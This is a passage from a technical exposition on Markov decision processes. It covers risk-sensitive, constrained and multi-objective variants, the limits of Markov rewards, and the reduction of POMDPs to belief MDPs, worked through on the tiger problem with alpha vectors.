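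In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) fix a target λ, add the amount still needed to the state, minimise the probability of ending at or below λ, and then adjust λ. They prove that a deterministic history-dependent policy is optimal for total reward over a finite horizon. They also look for the stationary policy with the best value-at-risk for the reward in a single step after the process has reached its steady state. A deterministic policy is enough here because the long-run share of steps with a reward of at most λ is a long-run average.

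### Constraints and several rewards

The kiosk owner's limit on descaling applied to an average, so the attendant had to randomise but did not have to remember. If the owner instead allows at most one descaling in any ten-round day, the attendant has to know whether it has already happened. Adding a yes-or-no entry for this to the state fixes the model.

With limits on long-run frequencies, the agent may need to know the time but not its history, as in the earlier two-room problem. Derman and Strauch cite a condition under which stationary policies suffice: under every deterministic stationary policy, the process can settle for good in only one group of states. The two-room problem fails this condition because a policy of never leaving keeps the agent in whichever room it starts in.

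An agent may also have several rewards or costs that its designer doesn't want to combine into one number. The outcome is then a vector, and it is Pareto-optimal if no policy improves one entry without making another worse. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) study vectors of expected discounted costs and cite an earlier theorem that Markov policies reach every Pareto-optimal vector. In their example, the first action determines all the costs. With γ = 0.8, going left costs (4, 0) and going right costs (0, 4). Tossing a coin to choose between them costs (2, 2) on average, which is also Pareto-optimal, but no deterministic policy achieves it.

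Feinstein and colleagues also show that a designer can't always choose a vector separately for each starting state. In the earlier a, b, c example, suppose L incurs only the first cost and R only the second. A run from a or b can incur either cost, but no single Markov policy plays L at c when the run starts in a and R when it starts in b.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest that the best choice for an agent that maximises the smaller of two expected total rewards may depend on how much of each reward it has already collected. The agent doesn't need this information in their example, where one action gives 1 of the first reward and the other gives 1 of the second. With γ = 0.8, choosing by a fair coin toss at every step gives an expected total of 2.5 for each reward, and no policy can do better because the two totals always add up to 5. The past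 does matter if the agent instead maximises the expected value of the smaller total in each run, because it then has to keep the two totals balanced during the run.

### Several possible environments

In a multi-environment MDP, the agent faces one of a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, but doesn't know which one. There are no probabilities over the list, and a policy's value is its expected reward in the environment where that reward is lowest. The agent can't add the environment to the state, but its history contains clues about which environment it is in, as in Grand-Clément's example.

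If each environment had a known probability, the problem would be a POMDP whose hidden state includes the environment. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) ask how much harder planning becomes without those probabilities. The task is to decide whether some policy guarantees at least a given expected reward over a finite horizon.

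Four complexity classes appear in their results. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The existential theory of the reals, ∃ℝ, contains those that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. NP lies within ∃ℝ, which lies within PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

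| Problem | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, any policy | P | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP, Markov policies | P | ∃ℝ-complete |
| POMDP with no informative observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| POMDP with no randomness in transitions or observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| POMDP, any policy | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, policies that use only the latest observation and the time | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

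Bovy and colleagues explain part of this pattern by imagining an adversary that picks the environment at random with known probabilities. If every environment is a POMDP with no informative observations, the mixture is another POMDP of the same type, so the problem stays NP-complete. A mixture of MDPs is not an MDP, because the agent can't see which one it is in, and the problem goes from being in P to being PSPACE-complete. Uncertainty about observations can have the same effect. If the agent doesn't know which labelling of the states is in use, planning is PSPACE-complete even when it knows the transition probabilities and always sees a distinct label for each state.

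The last row reflects the need to randomise. In each environment, a policy's value is a polynomial in its action probabilities and is linear in each probability separately. With one environment, the agent can therefore move each probability to 0 or 1 without lowering the value, so the solution can be a list of actions, which an algorithm can check. With several environments, the smallest of the polynomials may be highest at probabilities between 0 and 1, so the solution is a set of real numbers. For policies with a fixed, finite memory, the problem likewise changes from NP-complete to ∃ℝ-complete.

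In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues (2025) consider requirements on infinite runs, such as eventually answering every request. They prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether policies can bring the chance of success as close to 1 as desired in every environment. If the number of environments is fixed, the problem is in P. Deterministic policies are enough for this question, but the agent may need to randomise when the best achievable chance is below 1.

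### What a reward function can express

In reinforcement learning, designers usually specify a goal as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest transition. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. A goal could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and the paper gave counterexamples for all three. In one, an agent moves between two states with two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states, are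 optimal too. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is another such goal.

Similarly, some rankings of runs can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current choice. Suppose an agent chooses red or blue twice, and its designer wants both choices to be the same colour. Ranking red-red above red-blue requires red to earn more than blue on the second choice, while ranking blue-blue above blue-red requires red to earn less. A reward can meet both requirements if the first colour is added to the state.

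Abel and colleagues can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given finite environment. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the designer's requirements become linear inequalities. They applied the test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

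Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied by starting from preferences over probability distributions of histories. They use the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- the agent can compare any two distributions;
- its preferences don't go round in a circle;
- mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better;
- for any three options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

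These axioms guarantee a utility function u over histories. The reward for a step can then simply be the change in u, but that reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth axiom is both necessary and sufficient. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B only rescales the difference between them:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

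where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. They also published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The opening example satisfies the first four axioms and violates the fifth. Let u be 1 if the total is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, let A be the sure 1, and let B be the gamble. With no earlier reward, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.5, a difference of −0.5. After a step that earns 1, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, a difference of +0.5. Multiplying −0.5 by a discount factor between 0 and 1 cannot give +0.5.

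Adding to the state can repair a failure of the fifth axiom, but not of the other four. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. For instance, a designer may think no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. No single reward function represents that priority in general, however much history the state contains.

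Skalse and Abate prove that if a goal ranks policies by several expected totals, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. They also prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs the same way have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. A designer therefore can't make an agent risk-averse by replacing its reward with another Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the original.

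Some goals are about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward accordingly. But the list depends on the transition probabilities, so in general no single reward works in every environment.

How much these limits matter depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any given deterministic stationary policy optimal. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly because learning algorithms often end up with a policy that isn't optimal. Their results also affect methods that infer a reward from human behaviour or choices, since most of these assume a Markov reward and so use the wrong model when people care about something such a reward can't express.

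Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to a language, where a function's meaning is the preferences it expresses. They list more expressive alternatives, including reward machines, constraints and rankings with strict priorities. Some of these lose the convenience of dynamic programming.

### Risk when the state is hidden

When the state is hidden and the objective is an expected sum of rewards, the agent can act on its belief alone. With a risk-sensitive goal, the belief may not be enough. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, point out that an agent whose utility depends on its total cost may need to know the cost so far even if it knows the true state. If the agent sees its costs, it can keep a running total alongside its belief; otherwise it has to estimate the total too.

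Separate estimates of the hidden state and the total reward so far aren't enough to choose the best action. Suppose the state is X or Y with equal chance, and the agent has earned 0 or 1 with equal chance but can't see which. It can bet on X or on Y, and a correct bet earns 1. Its goal is a total of 2. If it earned 1 exactly when the state is X, betting on X reaches the goal half the time and betting on Y never does. If it earned 1 exactly when the state is Y, the reverse is true. The belief about the state and the distribution of earnings are the same in both cases, but the best bet is different.

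The general solution, which Laschos and colleagues credit to Bäuerle and Rieder, is to track the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. This distribution can be very large. Exponential utility allows a simpler method. Past costs cancel in an MDP with exponential utility, but they don't under partial observability because they may be correlated with the hidden state. The agent therefore tracks a reweighted belief, in which each possible past is weighted by its probability times the exponential of its cost.

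Laschos and colleagues extend this method to utility functions that are sums of exponentials, keeping one reweighted belief per term. With ten hidden states and three terms, the agent tracks 30 numbers along with its latest observation. A joint distribution over hidden states and cost, with the cost rounded to 100 levels, would require 1,000 numbers.

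## Turning a partially observed problem into one over beliefs

When an agent maximises an expected sum of rewards, its belief is as useful as its whole history. The belief can therefore replace the hidden state, which turns the POMDP into a fully observed problem called the belief MDP. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this result to Åström's 1965 paper. Rhenius (1974) and Yushkevich (1976) extended it to general state spaces, including continuous ones.

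### The procedure

The usual example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

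The reduction starts from a model consisting of states, actions, transition probabilities, observation probabilities, rewards, a discount factor and a prior b₀ over the starting state. The tiger problem has two states (tiger left and tiger right) and three actions (listen, open left and open right). Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and opening a door puts it on each side with probability 0.5. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. After listening, the agent hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.85 if it is there and 0.15 if it isn't. After opening a door, the agent hears each sound with probability 0.5, so the sound is uninformative. MIT's version has a discount factor of 0.75 and a prior of 0.5 for each side.

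The observation must depend only on the latest action and the new state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if it also depends on the previous state, we can include that state in the current one. Hauskrecht points out that when observations or actions are delayed, a belief about the current state is not enough, so the state must also include the observations and actions that have not yet arrived.

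Sampling a continuous process can break this condition too. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (Demirci, Pradhan and Yüksel, 2026) describes a sensor whose reading builds up between sampling times. The reading depends on the whole path of the state over the interval, so no function O(s′, a, o) exists and the sampled model isn't a POMDP. The paper replaces the sampled model with an approximation in which each reading depends on the state at a single moment, plus noise, and proves that a policy computed from this approximation is nearly optimal for the original process if the intervals are short enough.

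The next step is to derive the belief update. Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o. It moves to state s′ with probability Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), where the sum runs over all states s. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that it moves to s′ and observes o. Adding this up over all s′ gives the total probability of the observation,

P(o | b, a) = Σ O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

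with the outer sum over s′ and the inner one over s. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

This formula is the Bayes filter. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum in the numerator is b(s′). Starting from 0.5, a sound on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second sound on the left raises it to 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.970. If the second sound is on the right instead, the numerator is 0.15 × 0.85 and the denominator is twice that, so the belief returns to 0.5.

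The sum over s matters when the state can change. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the others look identical. An agent that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. If a wall blocks its move in either direction, it stays put. It starts in square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its belief over the four squares becomes (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is about (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Not seeing the goal is informative because an agent moving east from square 2 would probably have reached it.

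Once we have beliefs, we can define their rewards. The expected reward for taking action a with belief b is

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a).

If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. Listening always has a reward of −1.

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door | Probability that the next sound is on the left |
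|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 | 0.5 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.745 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | 6.7 | 0.829 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows show why the agent can't act on the most likely state alone. The tiger is most likely on the left in both, but opening the right door is a good bet in only one.

The transition probabilities of the belief MDP come from the probabilities of the observations. Given b, a and o, the next belief is certain, so the probability of moving to a particular belief b′ is the total probability of the observations that lead there:

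P(b′ | b, a) = Σ P(o | b, a), summed over every o for which the Bayes filter gives b′.

If the agent listens when its belief is 0.85, its belief moves to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Weighted by probability, these average to the current belief of 0.85. This holds for any action that leaves the hidden state unchanged, so it is a useful check on the arithmetic. If the agent opens a door, both sounds lead to a belief of 0.5, so that transition has probability 1.

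Finally, we solve the MDP. Its Bellman equation is

V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where the sum runs over observations and b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o. To use the solution, the agent updates its belief after every observation and takes an action that attains the maximum. It needs no separate rule for when to gather information. Listening always costs 1, but it can lead to beliefs with a higher value, and the equation weighs one against the other. Solving the equation is the hard part. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017), in *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost*, point out that there are uncountably many beliefs even when the POMDP is finite.

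### Why the two problems are equivalent

For a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, we need to show that the beliefs form an MDP and that solving this MDP solves the original problem.

The agent can update its belief recursively. Let b be its belief about the hidden state after history h, and suppose it takes action a and then observes o. It chose a using only h and perhaps a coin toss, so the choice gives no new information about the hidden state. Given the current state and a, the next state and observation do not depend on anything earlier. The Bayes filter can therefore compute the correct belief after h, a and o from b, a and o alone.

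The belief also determines the expected reward of every action, because

E[R(s, a) | h, a] = Σ P(s | h) R(s, a) = ρ(b, a).

Two histories that lead to the same belief thus have the same expected reward for each action.

Next, we need to show that the belief process is Markov. The probability of observing o after history h and action a is Σ O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) P(s | h). This depends on h only through P(s | h), which is b(s), so it equals P(o | b, a). The next belief is a function of b, a and o, so given a, its distribution depends on the past only through b.

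It remains to check that the update doesn't depend on the policy that produced the history. Under a policy π, the probability of a sequence of hidden states s₀, …, sₜ together with the history a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ is

b₀(s₀) × Π π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ, sₖ) O(sₖ, aₖ, oₖ),

where the product runs over k from 1 to t, and hₖ₋₁ is the history before action k. The factors π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) are the same for every sequence of hidden states, since the policy has access only to the history. To get the belief, we divide by the total probability of the history, and these factors cancel. Two agents with different policies but the same prior and the same history have the same belief. If they didn't, the transition probabilities of the belief MDP would change with the policy, and we couldn't use one Bellman equation to compare policies.

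Now let V be the solution of the Bellman equation on beliefs. For any policy π of the POMDP and any history h with belief b,

Σ π(a | h) [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ] ≤ V(b),

which is the inequality from the fully observed case with beliefs in place of states. The rest of that proof carries over even though there are infinitely many beliefs. With finitely many actions, some action still attains the maximum, and with bounded rewards, the Bellman equation still has exactly one bounded solution.

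So no policy has a value above V(b₀), and a policy that always takes a maximising action achieves this value. For a discounted objective, some deterministic stationary policy on beliefs is therefore at least as good as every other policy, including randomised ones that use the full history. With a fixed horizon, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give another reason why the agent needn't randomise. An agent that remembers everything could make all its random draws before it starts, which amounts to choosing a deterministic policy at random. The expected value of doing this is an average over the values of deterministic policies, so at least one of them is at least as good. The argument applies only to a single agent that maximises an expectation without constraints.

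### Stationary on beliefs, but not in observations

A stationary policy on beliefs can depend on every observation the agent has made. Saldi and colleagues warn that we therefore can't, in general, infer much about the structure of an optimal policy in the original POMDP from its structure in the belief MDP.

In the tiger problem, suppose the agent's last two sounds were both on the right. If these are the only sounds since the agent last opened a door, the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 0.03. If two sounds on the left came before them, it is 0.5. No fixed number of recent sounds is enough to determine this probability, because the same number of earlier sounds on the other side could cancel them. The agent stores only one number, the probability itself, which depends on every sound since the last door was opened.

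So proving that a stationary policy is optimal for the belief MDP does not prove that the agent can act optimally on its latest observation alone, or even its latest hundred.

### Information states

The proof of equivalence used only two properties of the belief, and other summaries of the history can have them too. Suppose the agent keeps a summary z and updates it from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. Sinha and Mahajan call z an information state if it has both of these properties:

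- it determines the expected reward, so that E[R | h, a] = r(z, a) for some function r;
- it predicts its own next value, so that P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).

The Bellman equation with z in place of b then gives an optimal policy, by the same argument as before. A convenient way to check the second property is to show that z predicts the next observation. If it does, it also predicts z′, because z′ is a function of z, the action and the observation.

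The full history is an information state, and so is the belief. In the tiger problem, the agent can instead use an integer d, the number of sounds on the left minus the number on the right since it last opened a door. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85ᵈ / (0.85ᵈ + 0.15ᵈ), or 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970 for d = 0, 1 and 2. The agent adds or subtracts 1 after each sound, so it never needs Bayes' rule while it acts.

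The coffee machine problem simplifies in a similar way if the pump makes no sound. The attendant then learns nothing about the machine while brewing, and the probability of scale after n brews since the last descaling is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. The number of brews since descaling is therefore an information state, and an optimal policy can take the form "descale after a fixed number of brews".

These integers are just easier ways to store the belief. In other problems, a summary can leave out part of the belief. Suppose the hidden state of the tiger problem also includes the tiger's sex, which affects neither the sounds nor the rewards. The belief is now a distribution over four states, but the probability that the tiger is on the left is still an information state under Sinha and Mahajan's definition, because a summary needs only the information the agent uses to choose actions. Hauskrecht's definition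 of a sufficient information state excludes this summary, because it requires a summary to give the same distribution over hidden states as the full history, and so to contain the whole belief.

A more useful case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the state changes linearly, all noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the information state consists of a mean and a covariance, which the Kalman filter computes. The covariance doesn't depend on what the controller observes or does, so we can calculate it in advance for every time step. The controller then has to track only the mean and the time. With ten state variables, the mean is ten numbers, and tracking the covariance would add 55 more. MIT notes that in this special case, the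 controller can treat the most likely state as if it were certain and still act optimally.

Many summaries that agents use in practice, such as the last few observations, usually lack one or both properties, in which case the optimality theorem doesn't apply.

### What the reduction assumes

The reduction to beliefs requires a correct model. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward function on beliefs, ρ(b, a), looks strange because the agent seems to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that beliefs computed from a correct model are the true probabilities of the states, so ρ(b, a) is the true expected reward.

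That answer fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the tiger agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, but its model still uses 85%. After two sounds on the left, the agent computes a probability of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left and expects to earn 6.7 by opening the right door. The correct probability is 0.4225 / 0.545, about 0.775, and the true expected reward is −14.7. Exact beliefs are also unavailable in model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from experience without the transition and observation probabilities needed to compute them. Sinha and Mahajan give this as one of two main reasons for studying other kinds of agent memory, along with the amount of computation that beliefs require.

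The prior is part of the model. If it is only the agent's opinion, the theorem still applies, but "optimal" means best according to that opinion. An observer with a different prior may rank the policies differently.

The agent also needs perfect recall, including of its own actions. If it forgets whether it has just listened or opened a door, it can't tell whether the latest sound was informative. It would have to estimate how likely its policy was to open a door at that point, so the policy factors would no longer cancel and the belief would depend on the policy.

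Lastly, the objective has to be an expected sum of rewards, and not one of the risk-sensitive goals discussed earlier.

### Unknown parameters

An agent that is unsure about the model can still use the reduction if it treats the unknown quantities as part of the hidden state. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters. The new state is the pair (s, θ), and θ never changes. The prior is a distribution over pairs, and the update is

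b′(s′, θ) = O_θ(s′, a, o) Σ T_θ(s, a, s′) b(s, θ) / P(o | b, a),

where T_θ and O_θ are the transition and observation probabilities under θ, and the denominator again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the rewards depend on θ, they become R(s, θ, a).

Suppose the tiger agent's hearing is right either 85% or 65% of the time, and the agent initially gives each accuracy a probability of 0.5. After it hears two sounds on the left, the probability that the tiger is there is (0.7225 + 0.4225) / (0.745 + 0.545), or about 0.888. Opening the right door then has an expected reward of −2.4, compared with 6.7 for an agent that is certain its hearing is 85% accurate.

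The agent also updates its belief about its hearing. Matching sounds are more likely if its hearing is good, so the probability of 85% accuracy rises to 0.745 / 1.29, about 0.58. If the sounds conflict, it falls to 0.255 / 0.71, about 0.36, while the belief about the tiger goes back to 0.5. The integer d is no longer an information state because it is 0 both before the agent has heard anything and after two conflicting sounds, even though the agent should trust its hearing less in the second case.

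Learning about the model is now part of the problem, and the Bellman equation includes the value of that learning as it does for any other information. An agent may listen partly to find out how well it can hear, because knowing this will help it locate the tiger in later rounds. The belief is larger, however, because it must cover every pair of state and parameter value. Two states and ten candidate values of θ make twenty pairs, and a parameter that can take any value in a range makes infinitely many.

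All this depends on the prior including the true value of θ. The update multiplies old probabilities, so a value of θ that starts with probability zero keeps it whatever the agent observes. The failure is obvious when the agent observes something that has probability zero under its model, because the Bayes filter then has to divide by zero. More often, the calculation gives the wrong answer without any such error.

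For example, suppose an echo makes the tiger's sound come from the wrong door 85% of the time, but the agent's prior allows only for hearing that is right 85% or 65% of the time. Suppose also that the agent sees what is behind each door it opens. It keeps finding tigers where it didn't expect them, so its belief settles on 65%, which is closer to the true accuracy of 15%. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent with 65% accuracy should wait until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other. At that point, this agent believes the opposite door is safe with probability 0.957, but the tiger is behind that door with probability 0.9998. More experience won't help, because both accuracies in the prior imply that the sound usually comes from the tiger's door.

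Assigning the truth even a small positive probability makes a large difference. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.01 to its hearing being right only 15% of the time, and 0.495 to each of the other two accuracies. Three times in a row, it hears two matching sounds, opens the opposite door and finds the tiger. The probability it assigns to 15% accuracy then rises to about 0.80.

Even a prior that includes the truth may not be enough if the agent's observations can't reveal it. If the agent never sees what is behind the doors, 15% accurate hearing with the tiger on the right produces the same pattern of sounds as 85% accurate hearing with the tiger on the left. No amount of listening will then change the relative probability that the prior gave to the two accuracies.

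### When an optimal policy exists in continuous spaces

Some action always attains the maximum in the Bellman equation when there are finitely many actions, but with infinitely many there may be no best action because every action has a better one. *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2014) describes an example by Huizhen Janey Yu that shows how hidden states can cause this problem.

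The hidden state is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and never changes. The agent sets a dial to a number a between 0 and 1, pays a, and sees a reading. It must then guess the state, with a large penalty for a wrong guess. In state 1 the reading is always 0, and in state 2 it is uniformly distributed between 0 and a. Any positive setting therefore reveals the state, because the reading in state 2 is almost surely not 0. If a is 0, the reading is 0 in both states and reveals nothing. No setting is optimal, because halving any positive setting saves money without losing information, and a setting of 0 leaves the agent with an even chance of the large penalty.

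Feinberg and colleagues work with costs, which the agent minimises. They prove that an optimal policy exists if four conditions hold:

- Costs have a lower limit, and either the agent discounts the future or no cost is negative.
- The cost doesn't jump upwards in the limit. If a series of states and actions approaches a limit, the cost there is no higher than the costs along the way approach. Actions also can't run off to infinity while their costs stay bounded.
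- A small change in the state or action makes only a small change in where the system goes next. Formally, the transitions are weakly continuous, which means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously.
- A small change in the state or action makes only a small change in the probability of every set of observations, with one bound that covers all sets at once. This is continuity in total variation.

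Under these conditions, there is an optimal policy that is stationary on beliefs, the Bellman equation holds, and backward induction over increasingly long horizons converges to the optimal cost. The conditions are not necessary, so a problem that violates them may still have an optimal policy.

The last condition is the most restrictive. Yu's example violates it because, in state 2, the probability of a reading of exactly 0 jumps from 0 to 1 when the dial reaches 0. A sensor that reports position without error also violates it. Positions 0.50 and 0.501 give similar readings, but the probability of reading exactly 0.50 is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. Adding Gaussian noise to the sensor fixes this, because the two distributions of readings then overlap almost completely.

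This theorem therefore does not cover models in which the agent sees some state variables exactly and others not at all. Much of the early work, including that of Rhenius and Yushkevich, studied such models. *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2014) gives separate conditions for them.

It isn't enough for the probability of each set of observations to vary continuously on its own, without a common bound. A counterexample by Feinberg and colleagues again has two hidden states that never change. In state 1, readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In state 2, they fall only in alternate stripes, whose width depends on the action. As the stripes narrow, the probability of any fixed set of readings approaches its probability in state 1. But an agent that knows where the stripes are can always check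 whether a reading falls in one. If the agent starts from even odds, its probability for state 2 becomes 2/3 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, however narrow the stripes are. In the limit, the stripes vanish and its belief stays at 1/2.

The Bayes filter doesn't have to be continuous, although an earlier set of conditions by Hernández-Lerma required it. In another example by Feinberg and colleagues, an alarm may sound after the agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1. If a is negative, the alarm sounds with probability |a| in state 1 and a² in state 2. If a is positive, the two probabilities swap. When both states are equally likely at first, an alarm at a = −0.1 raises the probability of state 1 to about 0.91, while an alarm at a = 0.1 lowers it to about 0.09. The gap between these updated probabilities widens as a approaches 0, but the alarm also becomes rarer, so the jump in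 the update has less and less effect on the distribution of the next belief. If the set of observations is finite or countable and the two conditions on costs hold, it is enough that the transitions are weakly continuous and that the probability of each observation varies continuously with the state and action.

An optimal policy can exist even when the agent has no practical way to compute its belief. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*, note that exact belief updates are generally intractable, except in a few special cases such as finite models and the Kalman filter. In a general nonlinear model with continuous states, the belief is a density function, which a finite list of numbers can usually only approximate.

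## Computing a policy over beliefs, and what makes it hard

In a finite POMDP, the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and updating it is quick. Choosing actions is harder because the Bellman equation has to hold at infinitely many beliefs, so a table can't store a value for each one. But for a fixed number of steps, the optimal value function consists of finitely many linear pieces, and an algorithm can compute and store each one exactly.

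### Alpha vectors

A conditional plan names a first action, then a next action for each observation that might follow, and so on until the last step. Suppose the agent commits to one plan. If the hidden state is s, the plan has some expected total reward α(s). The list of these numbers, one per state, is the plan's alpha vector. The agent doesn't know the state, so the plan's value at belief b is the average

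V(b) = Σ b(s) α(s).

This is linear in b. The belief affects only the weights, because the plan's actions depend on the observations and not on the belief.

The best value at b is the largest of these averages over all plans. There are finitely many plans, so with two states the value function is the upper edge of a finite set of straight lines. With more states, planes replace the lines. Either way, the function is piecewise linear and convex. Convexity means that being told more about the state never lowers the agent's expected value. In the tiger problem, an agent with one step left and a belief of 0.5 does best by listening, which is worth −1. If someone first told it where the tiger was, it could earn 10.

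MIT's *Partially observable MDPs* (2026) solves the tiger problem in this way. With one step remaining, a plan is a single action, and its vector lists its value if the tiger is on the left, then its value if the tiger is on the right. Listening has the vector (−1, −1), opening the left door has (−100, 10) and opening the right door has (10, −100). If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, which beats −1 when p exceeds 99/110 = 0.9. By symmetry, the same threshold applies to the left door, so the agent should open a door only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.9.

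We can build the vectors of longer plans from those of shorter ones. If a plan starts with action a and continues with a plan whose vector is αₒ after observation o, its own vector is

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ O(s′, a, o) αₒ(s′),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over observations. Take γ = 1, so that there is no discounting, and consider the plan "listen, then open the right door after a sound on the left, but listen again after a sound on the right". If the tiger is on the left, the plan is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, it is worth −1 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1 = −16.85.

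There are 27 two-step plans, but five of them are enough to give the best value at every belief.

| Two-step plan | Value if tiger left | Value if tiger right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left, then listen | −101 | 9 | below 0.019 |
| Listen, then open left after a sound on the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.019 to 0.386 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.386 to 0.614 |
| Listen, then open right after a sound on the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.614 to 0.981 |
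| Open right, then listen | 9 | −101 | above 0.981 |

The table omits the seemingly sensible plan of listening once and then opening the door opposite the sound. That plan is worth −7.5 wherever the tiger is, because the agent must open a door on evidence that is wrong 15% of the time.

### The tiger problem over three steps

To find the best value from a belief of 0.5, we work backwards.

- **One step left.** At beliefs of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, listening is best and is worth −1. At 0.970, opening the right door is best and is worth 6.68.
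- **Two steps left, belief 0.5.** Listening costs 1 and leads to 0.85 or 0.15, each of which is worth −1, so its total is −2. Opening a door has an expected reward of −45 and restarts the problem with one step left, for a total of −46. The best value is −2.
- **Two steps left, belief 0.85.** Listening costs 1. It leads to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255, so its total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.72. Opening the right door gives −6.5 − 1 = −7.5. The best value is 3.72, and by symmetry it is the same at 0.15.
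- **Three steps left, belief 0.5.** Listening gives −1 + 3.72 = 2.72. Opening a door gives −45 − 2 = −47. The best value is 2.72.

MIT gives 2.74 because its slides round 6.68 up to 6.7.

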